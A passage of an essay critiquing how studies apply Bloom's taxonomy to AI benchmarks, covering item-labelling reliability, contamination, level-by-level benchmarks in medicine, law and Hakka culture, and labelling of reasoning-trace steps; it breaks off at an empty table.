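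They report that most benchmarks concentrate on Remember and Understand. Professional exams and some general-knowledge benchmarks contain more items at Analyze and Evaluate, and items at Create are rare in all of them. They also compared how evenly each benchmark's items are spread over the categories. One measure runs from 0, when every item falls in the same category, to 1, when all categories have equal shares. GSM8K scores 0.21, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, scores 0.67.

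These measures show only how concentrated the items are, and Zhang and colleagues chart the shares of the six levels without giving percentages, so some of their statements are hard to check. For example, they write that Remember and Understand dominate the mathematics benchmarks, but they describe another chart as placing mathematics toward the upper levels. They also write in one passage that the benchmarks strongly emphasize procedural knowledge, but call it a neglected area in the conclusion.

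Individual examples also raise doubts about the labels. Zhang and colleagues illustrate Create with a multiple-choice question about a teacher who designs a new class curriculum. The solver has to pick the phrase that describes the teacher's role, such as a researcher or a developer of the curriculum. The solver is only classifying what the teacher did, which belongs to Understand, even though the teacher in the question creates something.

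The only worked example in the labelling model's instructions is also a problem. It gives a passage stating that Paris is the capital of France, asks for the capital of France, and labels the question Remember. But Remember means retrieving something from long-term memory, and here the solver can read the answer in the passage. A model that follows this example may label many reading-comprehension items Remember even though they require no recall.

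### When one level off counts as correct

To check the labels, Zhang and colleagues had three human experts and two other language models label a random sample of 800 items. Agreement was at least 90% in all five groups of benchmarks, but they counted two labels as agreeing if they were no more than one level apart. They call this an established principle in education and cite a study of an anatomy course.

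One can work out how often labellers would agree under this rule if they never read the questions. Suppose two people draw labels at random in the proportions that Huber and Niklaus found: 1 Remember, 11 Understand, 15 Apply and 16 Analyze out of 43. The probability that they draw the same level is

(1² + 11² + 15² + 16²) ÷ 43² = 603/1849, or 33%.

They land one level apart if one draws Remember and the other Understand, or Understand and Apply, or Apply and Analyze, in either order. The probability of this is

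2 × (1 × 11 + 11 × 15 + 15 × 16) ÷ 43² = 832/1849, or 45%.

Under the one-level-off rule, then, the two agree 1435 times in 1849, or 78% of the time, without having looked at a single question.

This baseline depends on how the labels are spread over the levels. Random labels spread evenly over all six levels would agree 44% of the time under the rule, while labels confined to two neighbouring levels would always agree. Zhang and colleagues report that many benchmarks concentrate on the neighbouring levels Remember and Understand. If nine in ten labels fall on those two levels, random labellers agree under the rule at least 81% of the time. So if the finding about coverage is accurate, an agreement rate above 90% is weaker evidence for it than it would be if the labels were spread evenly.

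A check that accepts labels one level apart can hide disagreement, as Huber and Niklaus's labels show. GPT-4 would have passed, because it came within one level of the human label on 39 of the 43 tasks (91%), but it matched the label exactly on 65%. Even the classifier they discarded came within one level on 28 tasks (65%), although its kappa was close to zero.

A high rate under this rule suggests that the labels contain few large errors, such as a recall question labelled Create, but it can't confirm the study's main result. If every item in a benchmark belonged at Apply and a model labelled them all Understand, the model would get 100% under the rule, even though its labels would show no Apply items. Supporting a claim about which levels the benchmarks cover requires exact agreement, or a weighted kappa, between people who labelled the items independently.

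Zhang and colleagues also trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on items from the higher levels, the lower levels, or a full mix, and then tested each copy at all six levels. If the labels mark real differences in the abilities that items require, training on one group of levels should help most with that group.

As predicted, training on the higher levels raised the Analyze score from 0.761 to 0.816 and the Evaluate score from 0.675 to 0.722, with smaller changes at the other levels. Training on the lower levels raised the Understand score by 0.018 but, contrary to the prediction, raised the Analyze score by slightly more. Training on the full mix left the model with lower scores at every level than it had without extra training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mixing different kinds of items adds noise.

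The training results are weak evidence for the labels. Zhang and colleagues give one score for each combination, with no margin of error, so changes of one or two points may be due to chance. The two groups of items may also differ in ways unrelated to Bloom's levels, such as length or difficulty. Their sample items are multiple-choice questions, even at the Create level. In one, the question is whether the solver can design a decision tree, and the correct option describes how to do it, so a solver can answer correctly by recognizing a good description without designing anything.

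### Why the two studies found different gaps

Huber and Niklaus placed almost no tasks at Remember and most at Apply or Analyze, whereas Zhang and colleagues placed most items at Remember and Understand. Both results can be right because the two groups labelled different material.

The choice of benchmarks probably explains much of the difference. BIG-Bench Hard supplies 27 of Huber and Niklaus's 43 tasks, and its puzzles about shuffled objects, logical arguments and dates rarely test recall of a fact. Such recall questions are common in general-knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. Zhang and colleagues included MMLU and several benchmarks like it. Huber and Niklaus left MMLU out because its items vary too much for a single label. They note that in college biology, one question may test recall of a simple fact while the next requires complex reasoning about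 a scenario.

The two studies also counted differently. Huber and Niklaus counted each task once, so sorting words alphabetically counts for as much in their totals as the whole of GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues labelled each item, so they could describe the mixture of levels within a benchmark. Labelling each item is better for a mixed benchmark like MMLU, provided that the labels are right.

Even if both studies had used the same items, their labelling rules would still differ. The two people in Huber and Niklaus's study put questions about a given paragraph at Understand. The four models and the worked example in Zhang and colleagues' instructions put them at Remember. This rule alone can move every reading-comprehension item from one level to another. If a level seems to have few or no questions, the benchmarks may lack them, or the rule may have put them at another level.

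### The level depends on who answers

Better rules would reduce these disagreements, but a deeper objection is that no label for an item can be right for every solver. A level describes the thinking an answer requires, which depends on what the solver already knows, as with the student who has already seen the two-switch circuit in class.

A teacher at least knows roughly what the class has covered, but outsiders seldom know exactly what is in the enormous collections of text that language models learn from. If a benchmark's questions and answers are in the training data, a model may reproduce an answer that a student would have to work out. Researchers call this contamination and usually worry that it inflates scores, but it also makes the labels wrong. A question that requires analysis from a student requires only recall from a model that has memorized the answer, so the model's correct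 answer counts toward Analyze when it belongs under Remember.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items labeled Analyze, and a model has memorized the answers to 40 of them. Those 40 items test only its recall. It gets them all right and solves 36 of the other 60, so its reported score for Analyze is 76%, but it solved only 60% of the items it had to analyze. A second model that has memorized none of the answers has to analyze all 100 items. If it solves 70, it scores lower than the first model, although it is better at analysis.

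Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, make a related argument in Bloom's terms. People can't memorize the web, so they usually apply a general rule where a model may remember the answer. An observer who sees a model answer correctly may therefore assume that it understood or applied something, as a person would have. To distinguish the levels, Bonial and colleagues use the 1956 description of Application, which involves using earlier learning to solve a new, unseen problem. By that definition, nobody can tell whether a question tests Apply without knowing what the solver has seen.

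Bonial and colleagues also argue that language models reach Understand but not Apply. They cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which models did worse when a familiar task changed, for example when arithmetic moved from base 10 to base 9. They also cite a 2023 study that used stories in which someone makes a social blunder. The best models scored 0.4, while children aged nine to eleven average 0.82. The models tested are now old, and the claim doesn't cover systems that use tools. Bonial and colleagues also infer that a model that can't apply knowledge can't evaluate or create either. This assumes that each level depends on the ones below it, which studies of students failed to establish. The objection about labels doesn't depend on any of these arguments, because it would hold even for a model that could apply knowledge but happened to remember the answer.

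Solvers can differ in their tools as well as their memory. Huber and Niklaus point out that a simple program can do arithmetic or work out whether a logical expression is true. If the harness (the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and instructions during a test) includes a calculator, the model only has to recognize the problem and enter the numbers, while a person doing the same sum on paper carries out the whole procedure. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) reports that models also differ from one another in the share of recall steps in the text they write before answering.

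### Fixed rules and unseen items

The best reply to the objection is to specify which solver the label applies to. A researcher can define an item's level as the thinking it requires from a solver who has the relevant background knowledge but has never seen the item or its solution. Two labellers can then discuss the same imagined solver. The researcher still has to make sure that the real solver resembles the imagined one, by testing it on items it hasn't seen.

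The labelling rules have to settle the cases in which the two studies went astray. They should tell labellers to judge what the solver must do, not what a person in the question does, which would move the curriculum question out of Create. They should also say what to do when a passage contains the answer, and how to treat a multiple-choice question about designing something. Many items require several kinds of thinking, so the rules must say whether the label refers to the most complex step or to the main one. (Some researchers avoid this choice by rating how much of each ability an item demands.)

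Researchers sometimes have a model assign Bloom levels without giving it definitions of them. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a large collection of web documents, labelled its documents this way, relying on what the model had learned about the taxonomy in training. The labels describe the thinking that a document's author demonstrates, and the method may have been good enough for that purpose. If test questions were labelled this way, nobody could say why one was at Apply and not at Understand.

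Unseen items can be newly written questions that a model's developers have had no chance to train on, or altered versions of old ones. Bonial and colleagues recommend small changes that keep the wording nearly the same but reverse the correct answer, such as swapping two people's roles or adding a negation. They also recommend changing names and replacing common situations with uncommon ones. They think benchmark creators should state what makes an item new, remove duplicates and, where they can, check for overlap with common training data.

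Using an invented phrase in a test question rules out recall, because no model could have memorized its meaning. Bonial and colleagues told models that "winking at pringles" means to indulge in frivolity, then used the phrase in new sentences. The models could interpret it correctly after a single definition. Such an item tests Understand more convincingly than a question about a familiar idiom would. To test Apply, Bonial and colleagues suggest following it with items that use the new definition in a different kind of problem.

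This reply answers most of the objection, but "unseen" is a matter of degree. A model that has never seen a particular item may still have seen a thousand with the same solution, just as a student who has practised one type of circuit problem all week isn't really facing a new problem when given another on Friday. The revised taxonomy separates executing a procedure on a familiar task from implementing it on an unfamiliar one, but it gives no measure of how unfamiliar the task must be, so two careful researchers could disagree about whether an item is new enough.

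Comparing a model's scores on original and altered items can help show whether it answered the originals from memory. If it gets 80% on the original Analyze items and 78% on the altered ones, it probably didn't depend on remembering the originals. If its score falls to 50%, recall is one explanation, but the altered items may also be harder. Arithmetic in base 9, for example, is harder than in base 10 for people too. A researcher can give both versions to people who have seen neither. If they score about the same on both, the model's drop is much better evidence that it answered the original items from memory.

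## Do AI systems do worse at the higher levels?

Huber and Niklaus averaged scores by Bloom level using benchmarks that other people had written for other purposes. Several groups have instead built benchmarks level by level, which gives them more control over what changes between levels. Their results conflict. In medicine, scores fall steeply toward the top level. GPT-4 did worst at the bottom level in Chinese law, as did every model that answered questions about Hakka culture from memory. Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers asked the questions and marked the answers. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but tests of newer models have the same problems.

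### Three levels of medicine

*Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels that follow a doctor's training. Trainees learn facts from lectures and textbooks as students, apply them to simple cases as interns, and diagnose and treat patients as residents. The bottom level roughly covers Remember and Understand, the middle level covers Apply, and the top level requires planning and solving a realistic problem.

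The bottom level uses 3,611 multiple-choice questions from American and Indian medical exams. One asks which of five enzymes a 25-year-old man with pain in his left shoulder most likely lacks. The middle level uses the same questions rewritten in three new formats, with two versions of each, for a total of 21,666 items. GPT-4o helped by writing statements and wrong options, and doctors who checked a sample found errors in about 5% of it.

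The top level uses 2,176 real admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 42 diseases. The model reads the patient's history and can request a physical examination, laboratory tests, microbiology tests or scans. It has to specify which tests to run, and it sees the results before it gives a diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues used only diseases that also appear in the exam questions, so that a fall in scores wouldn't simply reflect unfamiliar subject matter.

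They also corrected for guessing, because a true-or-false item is easier to guess than one with five options:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance accuracy) ÷ (1 − chance accuracy)

A model that answers 60% of five-option questions correctly, where guessing gives 20%, scores (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or 50%.

At the top level, a correct diagnosis scores the share of the tests in the hospital's record that the model ordered, and a wrong one scores zero. If the record lists ten tests and the model ordered three of them, a correct diagnosis scores about 0.3.

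Zhou and colleagues tested 32 general models from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, GPT and DeepSeek) and eight medical ones. The table gives the scores of one strong model from each family. The last column counts only whether the diagnosis was right.

| Model | Bottom | Middle | Top | Top, diagnosis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 49.2 | 19.3 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.1 | 42.5 | 19.4 | 53.6 |
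| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.8 | 45.0 | 15.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama3-70B | 62.3 | 39.0 | 18.1 | 38.1 |
| Phi4-14B | 54.4 | 36.4 | 12.2 | 39.2 |
| Gemma2-27B | 52.1 | 31.9 | 10.6 | 33.4 |

All six models scored lower at each level than at the one below. DeepSeek-R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, did better at every level but followed the same pattern, scoring 81.9, 65.5 and 26.5. Extra training on medical material raised scores at the lower two levels by up to 15 points. It did not significantly raise scores at the top level, where some medical models did worse than the general models they came from.

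### Where the fall comes from

The drop in scores from the middle level to the top depends almost entirely on how the answers are marked. When only the diagnosis is marked, three of the six models do better at the top level than at the middle one, GPT-4o does equally well, and only Qwen does clearly worse.

Zhou and colleagues count the tests because a doctor who misses critical information can do far more harm than one who orders an unnecessary test. But the hospital's record lists every test the patient had, whether or not it mattered to the diagnosis. The models were also instructed to order tests only when necessary, so a model could lose marks for following its instructions. The top score therefore partly measures how closely a model's orders match one hospital's practices.

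Most of the fall from the bottom level to the middle comes from one of the three new formats, as these scores show:

| Format | What the model has to do | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question (bottom level) | choose the missing enzyme from the options | 71.2 | 72.1 |
| Multi-step rectification | check the option that "Alice" chose and correct it if it is wrong | 66.3 | 67.4 |
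| Statement validation | say whether a statement that names one enzyme is correct | 58.8 | 53.7 |
| Answer existence judgment | say whether the right enzyme is among the options, as it is half the time | 22.4 | 6.3 |

DeepSeek-V3's score of 6.3 corresponds to about 53% correct answers on yes/no questions, where always answering "yes" would get 50%. Without the yes/no questions, its score drops by 12 points from the bottom level to the middle, rather than about 30, and GPT-4o's drops by 9 points rather than 22.

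Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to the larger number of possibilities a solver must consider when the answer may be missing. That may be part of the reason, but the models may also answer as if every exam question included its answer, since nearly all do. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 45 on the same format, so reasoning at length recovers much of the loss.

The formats also probably don't move an item up a level. Answering the original shoulder question already takes more than remembering, because a solver has to work out which disease the man has and then recall the enzyme. But one of the sample statements for the middle level is "MAP1B is the gene for Dentin mineralization". Judging whether that is true requires remembering a fact, and the revised taxonomy puts recognizing a fact under Remember.

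The testing conditions also changed between levels. The models saw five worked examples before each item at the lower two levels and none at the top. Two of the medical models scored close to zero at the top level because they repeated the instructions or wrote irrelevant text, so we can't tell from those scores whether they are also poor at diagnosis.

### Higher or just harder?

Zhou and colleagues gave 100 of their items to four licensed clinicians, who answered 68.8% correctly at the bottom level, 54.2% at the middle and 23.5% at the top. The clinicians also rated the higher levels as harder. These results mainly show that the items get more difficult, though Zhou and colleagues take them as support for their levels. The clinicians had already been through the training that the levels describe and still did badly at the top, so low scores there needn't mean that the models are weak at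 higher-level thinking.

Difficulty can vary a lot even within a level. In *ChatGPT-4's Level of Dermatological Knowledge Based on Board Examination Review Questions*, the model answered 81.9% of the Remember questions correctly, but it did better on those from the basic exam than on those from the more advanced exams. Scores tended to fall at the higher levels, though the trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Difficulty for people can also predict a model's mistakes. In *Assessing ChatGPT's Mastery of Bloom's Taxonomy Using Psychosomatic Medicine Exam Questions*, GPT-4 answered more than 90% of 307 exam questions correctly, and the questions it got right were significantly easier for people than the ones it got wrong.

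Recall can also be harder for a model than calculation. *LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested 51 models on 20 tasks in Chinese law, divided into memorizing, understanding and applying. In one applying task, the model reads an account of a crime and works out how much money it involved. GPT-4 got 77.6% of these right, but only 55.2% of the questions about basic legal knowledge, although it could choose from four options.

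The comparison can't establish that calculation is easier than recall in general, because the two tasks cover different material and the sums were marked leniently (an answer counted as correct if any number in it matched). But one clear case is enough to show that a Remember task can be harder for a model than an Apply task.

*InternLM-Law* (2024), a paper on a Chinese legal model, calls application the most difficult category in LawBench, but GPT-4 did worst at memorizing when tested without worked examples. It averaged 35.3 for memorizing, 54.4 for understanding and 54.0 for applying. However, the memorizing average comes from only two tasks, and it is lowered by GPT-4's score of 15.4 on one that asks for the text of a law given only its article number.

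### The same questions with and without an archive

A benchmark on the culture of Taiwan's Hakka minority better separates a question's Bloom level from its difficulty. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Domains for LLMs*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2024) took 1,693 encyclopedia entries on subjects such as festivals, food and architecture, and produced one multiple-choice question per entry at each of the six Bloom levels. The subject matter and format therefore stay nearly constant across levels.

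All four models that answered from memory scored lowest at Remember. GPT-4o got 72.7% at that level and 87.9% at Create, its highest score. A plausible reason is that little of what people write about Hakka culture ends up in training data. A model can't work out the name of a village festival that was missing from its training data, but it may be able to answer a question about the festival's significance by reasoning.

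Lee, Chang and colleagues tested this more directly in their 2025 follow-up, *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models*. They gave the questions to three newer models (gpt-4.1-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and llama-4-maverick) twice, first from memory and then with the ability to search an archive of Hakka texts. The table averages the three models' scores.

| Level | From memory | With the archive | Gain |
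|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 71.6% | 94.3% | 22.7 |
| Understand | 85.0% | 95.0% | 10.0 |
| Apply | 80.6% | 91.0% | 10.4 |
| Analyze | 81.5% | 90.7% | 9.3 |
| Evaluate | 85.3% | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| Create | 83.6% | 85.8% | 2.2 |

From memory, the models do worst at Remember. With the archive, they do worst at Create, and scores mostly fall as the level rises. The questions and their labels are the same in both columns, so the labels alone can't explain which items are hard. (With the archive, though, an item labelled Remember may test reading instead.)

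Lee and colleagues write that their results support earlier findings that models do better at the lower levels, but this holds only with the archive. They also report that level had no statistically significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.065), but this isn't good evidence that level makes no difference. Their test pools the results with and without the archive, which show opposite patterns that partly cancel out. The reported degrees of freedom also fit seven categories rather than six, so they may have entered the row of overall scores as if it were a seventh level.

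### Controls for format, length and grading

Testing whether level itself lowers scores requires holding other differences between questions constant. LawBench allows one such comparison, because its basic-knowledge and case-analysis questions come from the same exam collection and all have four options and one right answer. GPT-4 scored 55.2% on the knowledge questions and 48.6% on the cases. ChatGPT and two general-purpose Chinese models also scored 6 to 9 points lower on the cases. Two specialised legal models scored about the same on both, but their scores were close to or below the 25% expected from guessing.

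This is some of the better evidence that models do worse at a higher level, though the drop is much smaller than in medicine. It doesn't show whether the higher level or greater difficulty causes the drop, because law students may also find the cases harder.

A fuller design would test every level in every format. Suppose a model gets these scores:

| | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
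| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| Analysis | 70% | 50% |

Scores fall by 10 points from recall to analysis, and by 20 from multiple choice to open answers. A researcher who tests recall with multiple choice and analysis with open answers will see a 30-point drop and may attribute all of it to the higher level. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark has this weakness, because only its top level has open answers.

Length can lower scores in the same way. If a model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and one mistake ruins the answer, it gets a ten-step task right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), even if none of the steps involves a higher kind of thinking. A researcher can check for this by lengthening the recall items with routine steps until they have as many steps as the analysis items.

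The prompt also needs to be the same at every level. *SciEval* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 18,000 questions in biology, chemistry and physics, tested GPT-4 on four-option physics problems with three kinds of prompt. GPT-4 got 26% right when it answered directly, 18% when asked to reason step by step and 51% after three worked examples, but GPT-3.5-turbo did best with step-by-step reasoning. Using one prompt for all models can therefore favour some of them, so a careful study would try several prompts at each level.

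The grading rule can change which levels score higher. *Evaluating the Accuracy and Educational Potential of Generative AI Models* reports how three models answered pharmacy questions, with 90 answers at each of four levels. The share of fully correct answers fell from 86.7% at Remember to 83.3% at Understand, 74.4% at Apply and 65.6% at Analyze. But another 13 Analyze answers were partly correct, compared with none at Apply. If partly correct answers count as correct, Analyze rises to 80.0%, above Apply. To address this, researchers can publish results under both a strict and a lenient rule, and have graders mark answers without knowing the level.

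Controlling for difficulty requires a human baseline. A researcher could pair recall items with analysis items that people with the relevant background knowledge answer correctly just as often. If a model still does worse on the analysis items, the kind of thinking probably matters, but if the gap disappears, difficulty mostly explains the original drop. None of these benchmarks combines all of these controls, although the Hakka questions come close to controlling for subject matter and format.

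### Why Create is so hard to score

Huber and Niklaus noted that creative work has no maximum score. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways, but none gives a score they can compare directly with scores at other levels.

The Hakka benchmark avoids the problem by using multiple choice. A question might ask for an art exhibition about Hakka heritage, and the model picks from four proposals, one of which a panel of experts has chosen as the best. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts what the models can express and may underestimate their creativity. The format may also overestimate their creativity, because picking a good proposal is easier than thinking of one. Some items may not need much knowledge of Hakka culture, which would explain why the archive added only two points at Create. Researchers could check this by giving the items to people who know nothing about the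 Hakka. If they also score 80%, the items mostly test common sense.

In SciEval, people mark open answers instead. *Computing in the Life Sciences* (2024), a review, describes it as one of the few benchmarks with items at Evaluate and Create. Its top level includes questions about the principles, design and results of 12 basic university experiments. GPT-4 scored 93.3 on these, against an average of 73.9 on the fixed questions with set answers, and the other three models that took both parts also did better on the experiments. The higher scores at the top level may be due to easy experiments or generous marking. A mark close to 100 also shows only that an answer met the markers' requirements, so a brilliant design and an adequate one can get the same mark.

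Sun and colleagues noticed that the models were good at explaining and designing experiments but weaker at analysing the results. If designing an experiment counts as Create, the models did better at Bloom's highest level than at Analyse, a lower one.

Another method compares a model's text with a reference answer. LawBench does this for legal advice, using a measure called Rouge-L that rewards long sequences of words shared with the reference. GPT-4 scored 19.7, which measures how closely its wording matched the reference, not how much of its advice was right. Advice as good as the reference, or better, can score low because it is worded differently. Fei and colleagues accept that the measure can't fully reflect human judgement of quality.

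Graders can also say which of two answers they prefer, but this gives only relative results. Suppose graders prefer model A's short stories to model B's 60% of the time. They might prefer the same stories to those of a weaker model C 90% of the time. Rating systems that combine many such comparisons are also relative, because they predict the winner from the difference between two ratings, and adding 100 points to every rating would not change the predictions. A 60% win rate at Create and 76% accuracy at Analyze are therefore on different scales, and subtracting them doesn't show that the model did 16 points worse at Create.

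For some products, a researcher can set a minimum requirement. If the task is to design a circuit in which either of two switches can turn a lamp on or off, the score can be the share of circuits that work, which has a clear maximum. This score doesn't measure whether the design is original or elegant. For stories and exhibitions, graders could compare each model's work with a fixed collection of human work, which would keep the standard the same for new models. But the result would depend on whose work is in the collection, since a story that beats most first-year students' stories may lose to nearly every published one.

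## Do models move up through the levels as they reason?

Giving a whole item a single Bloom level leaves out how a solver reaches the answer. Many recent models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and researchers can label each step of that trace. For example, a model working out a shopping bill may restate the prices (Remember), multiply and add (Apply), then check the total (Evaluate). The label for the whole item would probably be Apply, which misses the restating and the checking.

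Two studies from 2026 label mathematics traces in this way. In one, traces tend to begin with recall and end with checking, but the levels in between don't follow Bloom's order. The other assumes that sound reasoning climbs steadily through the levels, and counts departures as faults. Its results hardly support this assumption, because most of the models skipped levels more often when they got the answer right.

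### The usual course of a trace

*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* covers seven reasoning models and 3,138 problems, from grade-school word problems to competition mathematics. The researchers had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, divide each trace wherever the kind of thinking changed and assign each piece a level. Two people then labelled 1,633 of these pieces. Agreement was very high, with a kappa of about 0.92 between each person and the model and 0.89 between the two people. But the people labelled pieces that the model had already cut to fit one level each, and they might have agreed less if they had divided the traces themselves.

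The table shows the percentage of steps at each level for four of the models.

| Level | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 11.8 | 13.5 | 9.4 | 28.4 |
| Understand | 24.0 | 18.7 | 18.8 | 21.0 |
| Apply | 32.9 | 44.2 | 33.4 | 26.9 |
| Analyze | 12.5 | 14.1 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
| Evaluate | 18.6 | 9.3 | 25.6 | 12.7 |
| Create | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

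In most models, Remember and Understand are common at the start of a trace and fade within the first fifth. Apply dominates the middle, and Evaluate rises toward the end. The researchers say this mirrors Bloom's hierarchy, but Analyze peaks in the first fifth, before the long stretch of Apply, even though Bloom's order puts it above Apply. The early peak makes sense, because a solver has to break a problem into parts before it knows what to calculate. One sample trace in the labelling instructions, about a girl reading a 120-page book, opens with a plan to find out how many pages she has read and how many are left. The instructions label this plan Analyze, and the arithmetic comes afterwards.

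The pattern is also an average over thousands of traces. In a single trace, a model may calculate, check, reread the question and calculate again, even though the average shows more checking near the end. The order of the levels varies with the task, too. When the models had to judge the order of adjectives in a phrase, Apply stayed low throughout and Evaluate was already common in the middle, because the task itself is judging.

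Phi-4-reasoning's large share of Remember labels is partly an effect of the labelling rules, which count restating something as remembering it. This model often ends by restating its answer and the required format many times, which the rules label as Remember even though repeating a sentence from a few lines earlier isn't recall in the taxonomy's sense.

### Jumps, breaks and overthinking

*BloomEval* (Duan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and judges each trace by its levels. The benchmark has 94,602 mathematics problems, of which 74,602 come from five existing collections that range from grade-school arithmetic to Olympiad and university problems. Remember and Create, the bottom and top levels, each made up less than 10% of those problems, so Duan and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write another 20,000 for these two levels. One Remember problem asks for the formula for the surface area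 of a regular icosahedron.

One of the sample Create problems is impossible. The task is to prove that any polygon with six or more sides can be divided into exactly three pentagons, but three pentagons have only 15 sides between them, so they can't cover the edge of a convex polygon with 100 sides. Any reference proof must therefore contain a mistake, whatever levels its steps have.

A step's level depends mainly on its verb. "Recall" indicates Remember, "calculate" indicates Apply and "verify" indicates Evaluate. A step with several operations gets the level of the highest one, so recalling a formula and calculating with it counts as Apply. A step that only restates something gets the lowest level that fits.

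Duan and colleagues then compare the levels in a trace with the level of the problem, and count three kinds of fault:

- A hierarchy break is a trace that never reaches the problem's level, such as one that stops at Apply on a Create problem.
- A hierarchy jump is a trace that leaves out a necessary level on the way up, for example by going from Understand straight to Create.
- Overthinking is going above the problem's level, for example by using a series expansion where a basic inequality would do.

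They tested 14 models on 1,000 problems spread evenly over the six levels. These are the average rates across the models:

| Fault | In correct answers | In incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy break | 9.1% | 35.1% |
| Hierarchy jump | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| Overthinking | 8.2% | 27.9% |

Breaks and overthinking were more frequent in incorrect answers, as Duan and colleagues write of such faults in general, but for 12 of the 14 models jumps were more frequent in correct answers. The difference was usually small, though o1-mini jumped in 24.5% of its correct answers and only 9.5% of its incorrect ones. If o1-mini got half the problems right, 72% of its traces with a jump would lead to a correct answer.

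The link between breaks and wrong answers is much stronger, but its cause is unclear. A model that gets stuck may stop before it reaches the problem's level, so the failure would cause the break. A trace also has more room to fall short on upper-level problems, and it can't fall short of Remember, the lowest level. If models fail more often on the upper levels, breaks will be more common among wrong answers for that reason alone.

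### Can the labels bear this weight?

Breaks and overthinking depend on the level assigned to the problem as well as the levels of the steps. If a problem that needs only Apply is labelled Analyze, a good solution is counted as a break. Duan and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B to label the problems. On a test set of 1,000 problems, the three models' average kappa with human experts was 0.81. Yet when the 14 tested models had to name a problem's level without being shown examples, they were right only 29.6% to 47.6% of the time, though many of them were newer and stronger than the three labellers.

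The two figures use different scales, but this explains little of the gap. On that test set, a plain kappa of 0.81 means that the labellers matched the experts on about 84% of problems, while the best tested model's 47.6% is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.37. A weighted kappa of 0.81 could result from far fewer exact matches, but Duan and colleagues don't mention weights.

A better explanation is that the labellers had more help. They got worked examples and instructions on what to look for, while the tested models saw only the problem. Duan and colleagues also picked these three labellers because they did best on the same test set, which somewhat inflates their scores.

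The verb list probably matters most. In a separate experiment, three mathematicians judged solutions by one of the tested models, Grok-3, to 400 upper-level problems. Kappa between the levels in its solutions and the reference levels was 0.81 with the full instructions, 0.42 without the verb list, and 0.38 when the model was only told to solve the problem step by step. These kappas measure agreement on the steps of a solution, while the earlier one probably measures agreement on whole problems, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, the drop without the verb list suggests that much of the high agreement comes from sharing a list. Two labellers with the same list can agree that "verify" means Evaluate without agreeing on what kind of thinking the problem required.

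The list doesn't settle every case either. Duan and colleagues based it on *Reevaluating Bloom's Taxonomy* (Stanny, 2016), but in Stanny's table "solve", "test" and "summarize" each appear at more than one level. BloomEval's rules also conflict. One rule classifies substituting a number to check whether it solves an equation as Understand, but its verb table gives "Verify x = 3 satisfies the equation" as an example of Evaluate, three levels higher.

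When the tested models could also see the steps of a solution, but not the level of each step, they named the problem's level correctly 42% to 58% of the time. This is still poor, because the steps nearly reveal the level. In most of the published samples, the number of steps equals the level: one step for Remember, four for Analyze and six for Create. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from inconsistent labels in the benchmark. Experts who reviewed samples changed 7.2% of the labels that two of the three labellers had agreed on, and 33.4% of those where all three had disagreed.

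In one of those disagreements, the labellers split among Apply, Analyze and Evaluate for an inequality problem. The stronger model reworked the problem and finished with an Evaluate step, checking the case where the two sides are equal. An expert then settled on Analyze because the check was secondary. By the benchmark's own definition, the reworked solution therefore goes one level too high and counts as overthinking.

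### Which moves go with correct answers?

The trace-profiling study is a more direct test because it measures moves between levels. The researchers fitted a statistical model to distinguish traces with correct answers from traces with incorrect ones, using 9,132 traces split evenly between the two. The model used the length of the trace, the share of text at each level, and how often each level followed each of the others.

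Length was the strongest predictor of correctness, with longer traces more often wrong. Given one correct and one incorrect trace, length alone picked out the correct one 61.3% of the time, and adding the levels raised this to 67.6%. But the share of traces classified correctly rose only from 62.3% to 63.1%, so the levels added only a little information.

Correct answers weren't consistently associated with moving up one level at a time. The move most strongly associated with them was from Apply to Evaluate, which skips Analyze. Several downward moves, including Evaluate to Remember and Apply to Understand, were also associated with correct answers. Of the four one-level upward moves among the largest effects, only Remember to Understand was associated with correct answers. Understand to Apply, Analyze to Evaluate and Evaluate to Create were associated with incorrect ones.

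These associations don't show whether a move helps or hurts. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect answers within each model and set of problems, but some problems in a set are harder than others. A model may switch between Analyze and Evaluate because it is struggling with a hard problem that it would have failed anyway. Still, if good reasoning worked by climbing one level at a time, most of the single climbs should have been associated with correct answers rather than incorrect ones.

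### Telling a model to climb

Researchers can also make a model move up through the levels and test whether its answers improve. In *BloomWise*, Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2024) tried this two years before they profiled traces. They wrote a prompt for each of the first five levels. The model answers a problem with the Remember prompt and then checks its answer. If it judges the answer wrong, it starts again with the Understand prompt, and so on up to Evaluate.

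They then ran every prompt on every problem, without stopping early. GPT-3.5-turbo, long since outdated, got these percentages right on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Prompt | GSM8K | SVAMP | Algebra | GSM-hard |
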